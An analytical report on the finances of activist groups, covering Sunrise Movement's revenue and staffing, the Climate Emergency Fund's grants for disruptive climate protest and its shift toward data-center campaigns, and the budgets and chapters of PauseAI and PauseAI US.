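The funders column mostly covers the 501(c)(3), because a 501(c)(4) does not have to name its donors publicly. The column also omits George Soros's Open Society Foundations, which gave Sunrise $2 million between 2019 and 2023, according to The Intercept's *Sunrise Movement, Founded to Fight Climate Change, Pivots to Fighting Trump*. MacArthur's grants each covered two years.

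Most of Sunrise's money cannot be traced to a named foundation. Open Society, Hewlett, Packard, MacArthur and Wallace Global gave about $5.5 million in identifiable grants from 2019 to 2023, or 8% of the two entities' combined revenue of $69 million. Granted AI's *Sunrise Movement Education Fund*, compiled from foundations' tax returns, lists a larger total of $8.7 million from 28 funders. That is less than a fifth of the donations the 501(c)(3) alone reported in those five years. The rest probably came from individuals, donor-advised funds and other public charities, whose gifts do not appear in those returns.

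The gap is widest in 2020, when revenue more than tripled to $26 million. The sit-in had helped make Sunrise well known, but 2020 also brought a presidential election and large protests after the murder of George Floyd. *More than warming. How a climate group became diverse* (Ellfeldt, 2020) quotes a Sunrise organizer in Washington who said the protests had caused an "explosion" of interest in the local hub. The increase therefore cannot all be a delayed effect of the sit-in.

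Hub counts are also inexact. Ellfeldt reported that activists had "launched" more than 380 hubs over three years, which could include hubs that had closed. Compton Foundation's *Sunrise Movement Education Fund*, a grant page covering 2022 to 2024, mentions 300 existing hubs. By October 2025 Sunrise had more than 100. It had no formal national membership in 2020, though it had counted about 10,000 people as active members when it chose a presidential candidate to endorse.

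### Wallace Global and the larger foundations

The Wallace Global Fund, a climate funder with about $140 million in assets and a staff of five, mostly made grants of less than $100,000. In 2011 it brought together student leaders who wanted universities to sell their investments in coal and other fossil fuels. It then paid for eight field organizers, a number that soon grew to 40. Many of the students it supported later helped lead Sunrise, so part of its contribution to Sunrise came before any grant to the group.

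After the sit-in, the fund gave Sunrise its $250,000 Henry A. Wallace Award. According to Inside Philanthropy's *How a Green New Deal Backer Supports Movement Building*, Sunrise was to pass half of this to other activists and organizations and keep $125,000 for its own training and leadership work. The fund also committed $750,000 in 2019 to dozens of other groups that supported the Green New Deal. Together, the award and these grants made up a "million-dollar commitment" to the wider cause, of which Sunrise's own share was an eighth.

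Ellen Dorsey, the fund's executive director, said nobody could have predicted that the sit-in would make the Green New Deal a central political issue so quickly. She said the fund looked for good leaders, a sound strategy and a favorable political moment. A foundation that wanted measurable targets like those Pew had set for electricity policy would have struggled to justify such a grant. Lawrence thought some funders found organizing "a little foreign" and doubted it would achieve much.

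Some of those funders had changed their minds by 2020. Hewlett gave Sunrise $500,000 in 2019, a thousandth of its original pledge to ClimateWorks but more than a third of Sunrise's total 2018 income. Packard followed with two general support grants in 2020, according to the Packard Foundation's *Sunrise Movement Education Fund*. MacArthur first gave in 2021 and renewed its support in 2023, during what the MacArthur Foundation's *Sunrise Movement Education Fund* calls "a period of transition" for Sunrise.

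General support limits how directly a funder can influence a group's work. About 5% of the identifiable money from these three foundations went to improving the organization itself. In August 2020 Hewlett gave $71,500 for financial planning and managing growth, according to Hewlett Foundation's *Sunrise Movement Education Fund*. A year later Hewlett added $50,000 for a diversity and inclusion project, while Packard gave $45,000 for facilitated conversations within Sunrise. Sunrise received these grants while its payroll was growing and its members were arguing over who should make decisions.

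Sunrise still focused on organizing and elections rather than insider policy work after the larger foundations began funding it. In 2023 the Education Fund spent 80% of its budget on programs, which it described as summer camps that trained high school students to organize, a course for new local leaders, and canvassing in Miami. According to Siviq, the 501(c)(4) spent $136,501 on election activity in 2022 and only $3,505 on outside lobbyists. Sunrise did gain some inside influence when Prakash joined a nine-person task force that wrote climate recommendations for Joe Biden's 2020 campaign. But Sunrise was invited after it had become famous for protest and had endorsed Biden's rival, Bernie Sanders.

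### Giving Green's recommendation

In 2020 Giving Green, which advises donors on climate charities, recommended the Education Fund as one of its top choices. Some people in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most cost-effective ways to do good, objected strongly. In the forum discussion *Why I'm concerned about Giving Green*, the climate lead at Founders Pledge argued that the Clean Air Task Force, a policy organization, was a much better choice, and that further donations to Sunrise would probably achieve very little and had a significant chance of causing harm. Founders Pledge had a stake in the question because it ran a climate fund that featured policy charities.

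Giving Green removed its recommendation in 2021 but rejected part of the criticism. It estimated that Sunrise's past work had been extremely cost-effective. It reasoned that activism would do harm only if it damaged bipartisan climate bills and those bills would cut emissions substantially. It thought neither condition was likely to hold, though it was less certain about the second.

Giving Green found the critics more persuasive on whether Sunrise still needed the money. Sunrise had grown a lot and had already met some of its early goals, including getting climate onto the political agenda. It was also still working out its strategy for 2022 and later. Giving Green recommended no activist groups as top charities that year, choosing three insider organizations: the Clean Air Task Force, the Evergreen Collaborative and Carbon180. For donors who could give about $20,000 or more to progressive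 activism, it suggested the Green New Deal Network, a coalition that also made grants.

The tax returns support the concern that Sunrise had little need for more money. In 2020 the Education Fund took in $19.3 million, spent $4.4 million and ended the year with $17.5 million in net assets, about four years of spending at that rate. A $10,000 gift that December would have added little to what Sunrise could do the following year, while the same gift in 2016 would have raised U.S. Climate Plan's income by 8%. Donations can quickly become less useful to a charity once it becomes famous, though Giving Green could not have seen the full-year accounts when it made its recommendation.

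Its cost-effectiveness estimate was also uncertain. Giving Green said its models gave a "very imprecise signal" for policy organizations, partly because they measured the effects of particular bills better than they measured changes in public debate. The high estimate for past work may be right, but it is weak evidence that another donation in 2021 would have produced similar results.

### Smaller budgets after 2021

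Sunrise spent much of the new money on staff. In December 2020, more than 95% of the workers who voted chose to form a union, and management agreed to recognize it, according to a press release on Common Dreams. Wages across both entities then more than doubled in a year. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars, and asset figures are totals before subtracting debts.

| Year | Combined spending | Combined wages | 501(c)(3) assets | 501(c)(4) assets |
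|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6.4 | 3.0 | 17.6 | 6.9 |
| 2021 | 12.4 | 6.5 | 14.1 | 7.0 |
| 2022 | 12.5 | 6.9 | 14.0 | 4.4 |
| 2023 | 9.5 | 4.4 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| 2024 | 6.3 | not listed | 10.2 | 4.9 |

Adding the two entities' figures together may count some spending and assets twice. At the end of 2022, for example, the 501(c)(4) owed the Education Fund $958,330 under their cost-sharing agreement.

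Operating losses explain only part of the decline. The Education Fund reported a surplus of $6.3 million in 2021, yet its net assets fell by $3.5 million. The two entities' combined net assets at the end of 2020, plus their surpluses and losses for 2021 and 2022, come to $26.5 million, but they reported $16.4 million at the end of 2022. Sunrise may have corrected earlier accounts, for example by removing a large pledge that it had recorded too soon. In that case, the revenue figures for 2020 and 2021 could be too high by as much as $10 million in total.

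The Education Fund ran a deficit of $3.9 million in 2022 and $2.0 million in 2023. It had 109 employees in 2022, according to Cause IQ's *Sunrise Movement Education Fund*, and 71 in 2023, according to the fund's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*. The number working at any one time was probably lower. The returns do not show whether Sunrise laid people off or did not replace those who left.

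Some people paid by Sunrise were not employees. The Education Fund's grants, mainly to individuals, rose from $152,500 in 2022 to $608,184 in 2023. Its programs that year included a fellowship in Miami, so stipends may have replaced some salaries. The 2023 return also lists an estimated 43,590 volunteers, more than four times the number of active members in 2019. That estimate probably includes people who took part only once.

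By 2024 Sunrise's spending had fallen to half its 2022 level, and donations and other income roughly covered it. Sunrise still had an estimated $14 million in net assets, enough for more than two years of spending. In September 2025, 350.org had enough unrestricted money for about seven weeks. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because some of Sunrise's assets may have been restricted to particular uses.

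### A wider mission and another sit-in

In September 2025, delegates from Sunrise's hubs voted to widen its mission to include fighting authoritarianism, with 74% in favor. Executive director Aru Shiney-Ajay told The Intercept that Sunrise could not stop climate change under a "fascist government" and that its aim was still a federal climate law. Sunrise had taken up other causes before. In 2020 its members joined a campaign to cut Washington's police budget, and in 2024 it called on Biden to leave the presidential race.

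The decision came at a risky time for Sunrise's funding. President Trump had directed officials to investigate nonprofits and their donors for supposed links to terrorism, and the Justice Department had told prosecutors to investigate Open Society. Sunrise and Open Society said they rejected violence, and Sunrise had received no official notice that it was under investigation. But even a rumor of an investigation could make some foundations more cautious about supporting it.

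On 12 November 2026, almost exactly eight years after the Pelosi sit-in, Sunrise occupied the office of Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader. Democrats had just won control of Congress. According to KCBX's *Cal Poly students arrested at anti-Schumer protest* (2026), the protesters wanted senators to choose a different majority leader and end the filibuster. Police arrested 54 people, and another 150 visited the offices of all Senate Democrats, according to a Sunrise press release in Yellow Scene Magazine's *50+ Young People with the Sunrise Movement, Including Coloradans, Arrested*.

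The 2018 sit-in had drawn about 200 people and led to 51 arrests, so the two protests were almost the same size. In constant dollars, Sunrise spent nearly five times as much in 2024 as in 2018. The extra money may still have had an effect, because space and people's willingness to face arrest limit the size of a sit-in. Organizers had warned participants that police might arrest them, and Sunrise sought $24,000 afterward for bail and possible legal costs.

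The sociologist Dana Fisher (2026), in *What's Next for the Climate Movement?*, says it is too soon to tell whether the sit-in is a sign of revival. She describes the climate movement as in "abeyance", a period in which activists keep organizations going until conditions improve. As evidence, she cites Sunrise's website, where only one of the four campaigns was directly about climate. Sunrise's leaders would say the other campaigns are a necessary step toward a climate law.

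Senator Chris Van Hollen announced a challenge to Schumer after the sit-in, but other progressives had already been calling for new leadership. Schumer won by 38 votes to 12 on 1 December, according to *Unhinged Leftist Chains Himself to Chuck Schumer's Office Door to Protest Leadership* (2026), from the conservative outlet Townhall. Lawrence, who was raising Sunrise's money at the time of the Pelosi sit-in, had won a House seat in Michigan a few weeks earlier, according to Myler's *2 MSU students arrested in Sunrise Movement sit-in*.

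## The Climate Emergency Fund and money for disruptive protest

After the Schumer sit-in, Sunrise had to ask its own supporters for bail money. Even the Climate Emergency Fund, a US charity that makes grants for disruptive climate protest, would probably have refused a request for it. The fund's application rules exclude bail funds, political campaigns and illegal activities, according to the copy in TheShareWay's *Climate Emergency Fund*. A charity cannot pay for lawbreaking, but a group that plans to block a road needs to pay organizers who may later break the law.

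US charities can lose their tax exemption if unlawful activity is a substantial part of what they do. In 1975 the IRS denied an exemption to a peace group that mainly sponsored protests at which it urged people to break local laws. A foundation may still pay an organizer's salary or a trainer's fee. *Coco Gauff Won. So Did Climate Change Protestors*, an opinion article in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, argues that such funding is fully legal. But trustees who approve it must trust people they cannot supervise, and the foundation can still be named in a news story about arrests even if its grant was lawful.

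Disruptive groups also tend to make poor grant applicants. According to the same article, most activists have never spoken with a major donor and typically cannot draw up an annual budget. Climate Emergency Fund's *Case Statement* (2026) cites a ClimateWorks figure that only 1% of European foundation giving went to grassroots and movement building, and disruptive protest received a fraction of that. Although the fund uses this gap to raise money, the figure is consistent with the small shares in US grant records.

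### The founders and their successors

Rory Kennedy, a documentary filmmaker and daughter of Robert F. Kennedy, began discussing the idea for the fund with the investor Trevor Neilson after California's 2018 Woolsey Fire. They concluded that major social change had usually required street protest. They took the idea to Aileen Getty, an heir to the Getty oil fortune, and Sarah Ezzy, who worked with her on climate giving. The Climate Emergency Fund's 2022 tax return, *Form 990*, dates its incorporation to 18 June 2019. The fund launched publicly that July with $600,000. Stanford Social Innovation Review credits the whole sum to Getty, but The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Aileen Getty and Rory Kennedy Lead New Climate Fund to Support Activists* (2019) reported that she had pledged $500,000 of it.

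Two of the fund's first three grants went to the New York and Los Angeles branches of Extinction Rebellion, a movement that began in Britain in 2018 and became known for blocking roads and bridges. The third went to the Climate Mobilization, according to The Energy 202's *Cash, banners and bullhorns* (2019). Giving Compass later counted 26 grants worth about $800,000, an average of roughly $31,000.

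Some of this money went to groups that the fund's advisers had started. IISD's *Climate Emergency Fund Established to Support Climate Activists* lists Bill McKibben and the clinical psychologist Margaret Klein Salamon on the first advisory board. McKibben's 350.org received a grant, and Salamon had co-founded the Climate Mobilization. These overlaps were hard to avoid in such a small field, but they leave it unclear how widely the fund looked for applicants.

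Salamon became the fund's first executive director in 2021. In early 2022, the fund decided to support only groups that use disruptive tactics or directly assist those that do. Getty had wanted to "activate people" more broadly, and she told Stanford Social Innovation Review that the narrower focus did not match her values. She and Ezzy left the board in 2023.

By then the fund had other large donors. Cause IQ lists $1.25 million from the family foundation of the film director Adam McKay, who sits on the fund's board, $550,000 from the Eutopia Foundation and $475,000 from Getty's foundation. The fund says it has 5,800 donors, but its 2024 tax return shows nine of them supplied 62% of that year's contributions. The largest donor, whom the public copy of the return does not name, gave $1.39 million, a quarter of the total.

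### Income, grants and recipients

The table combines the fund's tax returns with its unaudited accounts for 2025. The 2019 figures come from InfluenceWatch's *Climate Emergency Fund*, and the 2021 figure comes from the fund's return for that year. Amounts are in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

| Year | Revenue | Grants | Organizations funded | People mobilized, by the fund's count |
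|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2.38 | at most 0.84 | – | – |
| 2021 | – | 1.34 | – | – |
| 2022 | 6.05 | 5.00 | – | – |
| 2023 | 4.80 | 3.60 | 34 | 214,000, including people trained |
| 2024 | 5.64 | 4.32 | 41 | 61,000, plus 27,000 trained |
| 2025 | 4.68 | 4.10 | 40 | over 110,000 |

In constant dollars, grants fell by about a quarter between 2022 and 2025. From 2023 to 2024, grants rose by a fifth and press mentions rose from 44,000 to 80,000, but the number of people trained or mobilized fell by more than half. Most of that drop could be due to one event, Extinction Rebellion's peaceful march in London in April 2023. The fund says the march drew 100,000 people, and the fund may have included them in that year's total.

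According to *Apply for a Grant*, Climate Emergency Fund usually gives $25,000 to $85,000 and advises groups to ask for less than $100,000. The average grant in 2025 was higher, at about $87,000, because a few recipients got much more.

| Largest US recipients, 2024 | Amount | Work |
|---|---|---|
| International Center on Nonviolent Conflict | $652,000 | Studies and teaches civil resistance |
| Climate Defiance, two entities | $493,292 | Confronts politicians and interrupts events |
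| Center for the Working Poor | $406,000 | Paul Engler's organization |
| Oil and Gas Action Network | $365,000 | Trains and sponsors local groups |
| New York Communities Organizing Fund | $230,000 | Community organizing |
| Ayni Institute | $163,000 | Carlos Saavedra's training institute |

The International Center, Engler's organization and Ayni, which study or teach disruptive protest, together received 28% of all grants. The fund also gave $100,000 to Yellow Dot Studios, McKay's nonprofit studio, for get-out-the-vote work.

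Another $1.5 million went to 23 organizations abroad, mostly in Europe. The return does not name them, so it is hard to check how much the fund gave Just Stop Oil, the British group that became famous in 2022 when two members threw soup at the glass over Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*. The fund says it provided over $1 million in seed funding, and that Just Stop Oil spent about $6.3 million between its launch in April 2022 and July 2024. Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that the fund supplied roughly 90% of the group's money in its first year and 50% in its second. If those shares are right and Just Stop Oil's income roughly matched its spending, the fund gave at least $2.5 million.

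The fund's grants came before the protests. The fund says that a seed grant usually lets an all-volunteer group pay two or three full-time activists, who then coordinate many volunteers. Resource mobilization theory would predict this sequence, though Just Stop Oil's founders already had organizing experience from running Insulate Britain's road blockades.

### What the charity may pay for

Climate Emergency Fund grantees must submit a budget before they receive any money. They then sign an agreement that rules out any use that could be unlawful, and at the end of the grant they account for their spending line by line. The fund's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that grants pay for recruitment, training, press support and art supplies, but "not protest itself". Most of the money goes toward organizers' wages, which often cover little more than living costs.

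This keeps the charity's money out of the unlawful act, but the charity still supports the group's overall strategy. Suppose a group has an $80,000 grant and $20,000 from small donors. The grant pays two organizers and the rent for a training hall, and the small gifts pay for everything a charity may not fund, such as a blockade. Without the grant, the group would have to spend the small gifts on wages, so the grant makes the blockade more likely even though none of it pays for the blockade.

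The fund overstates the protection when it tells donors that this design leaves them "fully insulated from legal risk". The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the Trump administration's methods for pursuing nonprofits include building anti-racketeering cases against foundations, even where no direct link appears between a grant and an act of civil disobedience. Even a case that fails in court could cost a foundation years of legal fees. In July 2025 Senator Ted Cruz also introduced a bill aimed at people who finance demonstrations. Donors seem to have noticed the risk. The fund's *2025 Annual Report* says that anonymous donations increased by 5,000% in a year, though it does not give the starting figure.

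### The fund's case that protest is cheap

As its simplest evidence, the fund compared press coverage of protests by its disruptive and non-disruptive grantees, including those from before the 2022 policy change.

| Median | Disruptive | Not disruptive |
|---|---|---|
| Press mentions | 135 | 8 |
| Press mentions per $1,000 | 3.04 | 0.11 |
| Press mentions per person attending | 0.567 | 0.002 |

The differences are so large that disruption very likely attracts more coverage. The size of the effect is less certain, because the fund does not say how many groups it compared, and it changed other things in 2022, including how it evaluated grantees. The last row also favors small stunts, since a march with 10,000 people needs 10,000 times as many stories as one person on a snooker table to get the same score. Counting mentions also does not distinguish hostile articles from sympathetic ones.

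The fund then tries to estimate what the protests achieved. For each estimate, it takes a large policy change, assigns the protesters part of the credit and divides the result by what the protests cost. Two of the three estimates concern the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 US law with $369 billion for climate and energy. One covers Sunrise's work, and the other covers protests against Joe Manchin, the senator who had been blocking the bill.

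| Protest and policy | Spending | Assumed credit | Claimed emissions avoided per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just Stop Oil and the end of new North Sea licenses | $6.3 million | 10% | 27.3 tons |
| Sunrise and the Inflation Reduction Act | $37 million | 20% | 35.1 tons |
| Protests against Manchin and the same law | $0.2 million | 0.1% | 32.5 tons |

For comparison, the fund cites a Founders Pledge estimate of 0.1 to 1 ton per dollar for the Clean Air Task Force, the policy organization that critics of Sunrise preferred. But the fund's results depend almost entirely on the shares of credit it assigns, and it offers no method for choosing them. It also calculates that ending new licenses will keep 1.72 billion tons of carbon dioxide in the ground, assuming that companies would otherwise have extracted 4 billion more barrels and that no other country will replace them. If Just Stop Oil deserves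 1% of the credit and other producers replace three-quarters of the oil, the result falls from 27.3 tons per dollar to about 0.7, within the range for the Clean Air Task Force.

The estimates for the Inflation Reduction Act are also out of date because they rely on a forecast from August 2022, before Congress repealed or cut short many of the law's clean energy subsidies in July 2025. The fund suggests that fear of more bad press may have led Manchin to announce his support the night before a planned protest. But he had been negotiating with Schumer for weeks, which is a simpler explanation.

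The fund also cites a 2021 Giving Green analysis that estimated the benefit of protest at 6 tons per dollar, though Giving Green stopped recommending Sunrise that year.

### Studies of the protests' effect on opinion

Better evidence comes from surveys of people before and after a protest. In a 2024 *Nature Sustainability* article, Markus Ostarek and colleagues used a YouGov panel of about 1,400 people to study the week in November 2022 when Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. Researchers call this a positive radical flank effect, and it resembles what Haines found in civil rights funding. But people who were becoming more sympathetic to environmental causes may have paid more attention to the news, so greater awareness did not necessarily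 cause the increase in support.

The study is not fully independent of the fund either. Several of its authors worked at Social Change Lab, a British research group that the fund lists as a grantee. One of them, Cathy Rogers, has since written an article with the fund's director. These ties don't justify dismissing a peer-reviewed result, but an unconnected team should try to replicate it.

The psychologists Ben Kenward and Cameron Brick surveyed Britons around the time of Extinction Rebellion's blockades of London in April 2019 and found that environmental attitudes grew stronger. The BBC broadcast a David Attenborough documentary about climate change during the protests, which could account for some of the shift. The fund did not yet exist, so the survey is evidence about a kind of protest the fund later paid for, not about its grants.

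### Objections to funding disruption

Many people dislike these tactics. In a University of Pennsylvania survey in late 2022, 46% of Americans said that disruptive protests, such as blocking traffic or damaging art, made them less supportive of action on climate change, while 13% said more supportive. Supporters of disruption reply that people predict their own reactions poorly, and the before-and-after studies found no general backlash against the cause. Salamon argues that protest sets the agenda. She was frustrated when people asked why Just Stop Oil had not targeted fossil fuel sites, because it had done so a few months earlier. Police made hundreds of arrests, but those protests got much less attention. Her argument is a good one when the public already agrees with the goal and has stopped thinking about it, but it is weaker for a cause that still has to persuade people.

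The fund did not know about the soup protest in advance, and Ezzy describes the outcomes of its hands-off approach as hit or miss. The fund's distance from the protests protects it legally but also prevents it from stopping one it thinks unwise.

The protests also brought harsher laws. Parliament passed acts in 2022 and 2023 that increased penalties for public nuisance and created new offenses such as locking on, in which protesters attach themselves to objects or each other. In July 2024 a judge sentenced Roger Hallam, a co-founder of Just Stop Oil, to five years in prison and four others to four years for conspiring to disrupt the M25. Much of the evidence came from an online call at which the five sought volunteers. An appeal court later shortened the sentences. The fund pays for recruitment, among other things, so an activity that looks like ordinary outreach in a budget can count as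 conspiracy under British law. The fund's agreement would forbid paying for such a call, but a funder cannot always know what recruiters will say.

The fund responds that people should keep using their right to protest, and notes that Australian courts struck down laws that authorities had used against its grantee Rising Tide. The rulings may encourage activists in Australia, but they don't help those in British prisons, who suffer most of the harm from a strategy that donors support without taking the same risks.

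Critics also object to the source of the money. Inside Philanthropy's *Some Climate Donors, Fed Up with “Gradualism,” Are Getting Behind Protest Movements* described the new fund as backed mostly by an oil heiress. Getty, whose family had sold Getty Oil in 1984, told The Energy 202 that her giving was a matter of both legacy and personal responsibility. Her departure is stronger evidence against the objection than her explanation, because it shows that her money did not give her control over the fund, which was paying for more confrontational protest than she wanted.

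Dependence on a few donors is a more serious problem than the source of their wealth. The fund often covers 50% to 95% of a grantee's annual operating costs, and a quarter of its own 2024 contributions came from one donor. If that donor stopped giving, several groups could lose most of their staff.

### The end of Just Stop Oil and the turn to data centers

Just Stop Oil announced in March 2025 that it would end its street protests, and held a last march in London that April. It said it had won its demand because the Labour government had promised no new oil and gas licenses. Long prison sentences had also made it harder for the group to continue.

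The fund spent $494,000 more than it took in that year. It ended 2025 with $1.33 million in net assets, enough for about three months of spending. Philip Eubanks, who had raised money for the Committee to Protect Journalists, succeeded Salamon in March 2026, and she became board chair. The 2025 report lists four staff members, including Eubanks, whereas the 2024 tax return listed eight employees over the year. The fund says it needs $12 million a year to fully support the disruptive climate movement, though Eubanks has also said $20 million.

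Its largest project is now the Climate Resistance Incubator, led by Engler, Saavedra and Sunrise's co-founder Varshini Prakash. The incubator coaches small teams through the kind of planning Sunrise did before its launch, and had four teams in early 2026. Climate Emergency Fund's *AI Data Centers* says the incubator's staff identified the spread of data centers as a rare chance to win support across party lines. Polling supports this. Rogers, Levin and Eubanks (2026), in *The Data Center Fight Is Going Global*, cite a Gallup survey in which 71% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area and 53% opposed a nuclear power plant.

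According to the fund's article in Common Dreams, more than a third of the money it had granted so far in 2026 went to groups planning campaigns on data centers and AI. The fund hopes to raise $4.5 million for this work. Of that, $2.5 million would go to the incubator and $2 million to startup grants of $25,000 to $100,000 for more than two dozen campaigns and organizers.

The fund therefore supports protest against AI infrastructure, but its aims differ from those of the AI pause groups. One campaign it features, in New Jersey, is calling for a statewide moratorium that ties data center construction to renewable energy. A company could meet that demand with enough solar power and still train a more capable model. No AI pause group appears among the fund's US grantees for 2024, and neither the fund nor its known large donors have announced a grant to one, even though a co-founder of Extinction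 Rebellion has taken up the issue.

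## Budgets, staff and funders of PauseAI and PauseAI US

PauseAI and PauseAI US make the same main demand, but each has its own leaders and staff and raises its own money. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software developer, started PauseAI in spring 2023 with a server on the chat platform Discord. Only a handful of people came to its first protest that May. PauseAI became a Dutch foundation in February 2024, according to its *Legal Information*.

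Holly Elmore began organizing in the United States in 2023. She had spent a decade in effective altruism, first as an organizer at Harvard and then at the research group Rethink Priorities, and left her job to campaign for a pause. PauseAI US is a 501(c)(3). Its 2024 tax return appears to be its first, since Siviq lists year-end net assets equal to that year's surplus.

It is less clear why the American group has stayed separate. Da Rui and Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, say only that it has "a different leadership team and approach". An AI policy advocate who commented on their appeal said the two groups had been closely linked at first, though formally independent, and that donors deserved a fuller history. A colleague replied that Fournes would answer when he returned from leave.

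One practical reason for having two entities is tax. American donors can deduct gifts to PauseAI US and easily give to it from a donor-advised fund, while donors in the Netherlands can get tax benefits by giving to the Dutch foundation. But PauseAI's other national chapters are also becoming separate legal entities while still accepting a common charter and message.

Sharing a name hurts both groups. The same advocate said he would give to neither, because Elmore had made what he called personal attacks on people in AI safety and PauseAI had kept the shared name. Another reader, who liked much of what Elmore wrote, was considering a gift to PauseAI US, partly because her criticism of Anthropic employees made it unlikely that they would soon donate heavily to the group.

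### From volunteers to a paid team

Almost everyone at PauseAI worked unpaid at first. An older, undated PauseAI plan lists more than 100 volunteers, about €90,000 in the bank, and hiring an organizing director as the next step. PauseAI later had enough money for two contractors, who helped run its first training conference in 2025.

In December 2025 PauseAI changed its leadership and began building a paid executive team. Before then, about twenty people had shared the leadership, and different members turned up to each meeting. Fournes, a former deep learning engineer who helped build the French chapter, now works with an organizing director and a communications director. PauseAI also hired several country organizers. Meindertsma chairs the foundation's board, whose members are unpaid.

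By June 2026 PauseAI had groups in more than 15 countries and had operated for three years on less than $600,000, an average of under $200,000 a year. Spending probably grew most toward the end of that period. If the new team cost $300,000 a year, the amount PauseAI says it needs to keep operating, the first half of 2026 alone would have used $150,000, a quarter of the three-year total.

Readers can check only part of the $600,000 against the foundation's own accounts. The foundation's first financial year runs from 13 February 2024 to 31 December 2025, and PauseAI promised to publish an annual report within six months of the year's end. The report will not cover the months before the foundation existed or the first half of 2026.

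PauseAI's total includes the British chapter's costs, which PauseAI paid, but may not include money that the French chapter raised for itself. PauseAI also received a grant of free advertising, worth up to $10,000 a month, from Google, one of the companies it wants to stop. Nonprofits often use less than the maximum, but the full amount for one year would have been worth a fifth of PauseAI's three-year budget.

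The $600,000 also leaves out unpaid full-time work. Fournes says he worked for PauseAI without pay for two years, mostly in France. Paying him $50,000 a year would have added about a sixth to the organization's costs. One software developer quit his job after attending a PauseAI conference and has volunteered full time since March 2026. PauseAI could do a lot with little money partly because some of its most committed people could afford to work without pay. It may not be able to count on this as it grows.

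### National chapters

PauseAI is now a federation. Its central team writes the shared mission and code of conduct, coordinates international campaigns, and licenses the name to chapters, which can lose the right to use it. Chapters decide most other things and are supposed to raise their own money.

PauseAI France has more than a hundred paying members and its own payroll, and da Rui and Fournes call it the first self-sustaining chapter. It started ten local groups between December 2025 and June 2026. In a campaign about AI and jobs, it held demonstrations in three cities at once and recruited six partner organizations. Supporters sent an estimated 1,000 or more emails to decision makers through Activoice, a tool for writing to representatives in under a minute.

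The British chapter's finances were much less secure. Miller put the cost of its staff and activities at about £100,000 a year, or roughly $130,000. PauseAI had paid all of it but could do so only until the end of June 2026, and the chapter had no money after that. Matilda da Rui, who co-wrote PauseAI's appeal with Fournes, had joined the chapter as deputy director. Making chapters independent reduced PauseAI's costs, but donors who cared about a pause could then receive appeals from both PauseAI and its chapters.

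PauseAI UK's most visible achievement was the London march of February 2026, which drew roughly 300 people. *One Year of PauseAI UK* says that PauseAI and Pull The Plug were equally represented, so PauseAI accounted for at most about 150 of them.

In Germany, volunteers do work that another group might pay staff to do. A full-time volunteer travels to a city to help a new local group hold its first event, and the national chapter supplies ideas for meetings and tries to make sure the group survives if its leader leaves. The German chapter also does some insider policy work, and has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, and persuaded 152 professors to sign a statement calling for limits on AI.

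### PauseCon and microgrants

PauseAI's main training program is PauseCon, a conference where volunteers learn to organize, speak to politicians and explain AI policy. Dozens attended the first one in 2025. While there, they practiced some of what they had learned by handing out leaflets and holding a protest.

About 80 people from 15 countries came to the second PauseCon, in Brussels in February 2026. Within weeks, attendees founded a Belgian chapter, held what PauseAI calls the year's largest AI safety events in the Czech Republic, and began exploring lawsuits against governments for neglecting AI risk. This suggests PauseCon can help people start groups as well as join them. But people who travel to Brussels for a training are already unusually committed, and some would probably have done the same without it. PauseAI has not published the cost of either conference.

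PauseAI also makes small grants to volunteers for events, videos and other projects. According to the older plan, these microgrants had already passed €40,000, or at least 7% of everything PauseAI had spent by June 2026. They suit a volunteer organization because a few hundred euros for a room or leaflets can make an event possible without adding staff. They cannot replace paid coordination, though. PauseAI says that local groups sometimes closed when one or two people became busy or moved away.

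### What more money would buy

In June 2026, da Rui and Fournes said PauseAI could operate until October, and they offered donors three possible budgets. Four months at PauseAI's minimum budget would cost $100,000, so it probably had about that much left.

| Annual budget | Staff | Other spending |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | The existing executive team | Two PauseCons a year |
| About $1 million | Adds an operations director, a policy director, a fundraising director and two regional organizers | Larger PauseCons, seed money and support for chapters, and new chapters in Asia |
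| About $3.5 million | Five regional organizers instead of two, senior public affairs staff, a content team and a chief of staff | First paid media campaigns and about ten times as much support for chapters |

Even the smallest budget is at least 50% higher than PauseAI's average so far. The $1 million budget would add five staff positions. If each cost $80,000 a year, they would use $400,000 of the extra $700,000, leaving $300,000 for chapters, conferences and reserves.

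PauseAI has wanted some of these posts for a long time. Its older plan had budgets of €200,000, €600,000 and more than €1.2 million. Under the second, PauseAI would have hired a policy director, a post that was still unfilled in 2026. PauseAI did hire for organizing and communications, which the older plan had also put first.

With a budget of $1 million, PauseAI would add five posts, only two of them for organizers. The policy director would work on PauseAI's proposals and run campaigns in which members of the public lobby their representatives, so the job combines insider policy work and mobilization. The largest budget would add more of both, with public affairs staff in places such as Britain and the European Union. PauseAI's leaders chose this mix themselves, so a later move toward policy work would not necessarily mean donors had pushed them into it.

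Fournes says he is more than 80% confident that PauseAI could build a large, effective movement in under two years with ten times the resources. Ten times its average budget would be about $2 million a year, between the two larger plans. His estimate is hard to test because no pause group has had that much money. PauseAI's record shows its staff can support volunteers cheaply, but a group's first chapters often attract the people who are easiest to recruit.

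### PauseAI US and its three employees

PauseAI US has spent more money in one country than PauseAI has across its whole federation, if its own figures for 2025 are right.

| Year | Income | Spending | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $288,319 | $249,095 | Tax return |
| 2025 | not yet reported | about $440,000 | The group's own estimate |
| 2026 | goal of $1 million | $440,000 planned | The group's own projection |

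PauseAI US spent about $690,000 in 2024 and 2025 combined, compared with less than $600,000 for PauseAI since 2023. It finished 2024 with $39,224 in net assets, enough for about two months at that year's rate of spending. Elmore set the $1 million goal for 2026 to build up reserves and hire beyond the existing staff of three.

The three employees are Elmore, Felix De Simone and Alvaro Cuba, who works mainly on fundraising. Elmore had never raised money before she started the group and says she did all of its fundraising herself in the early years.

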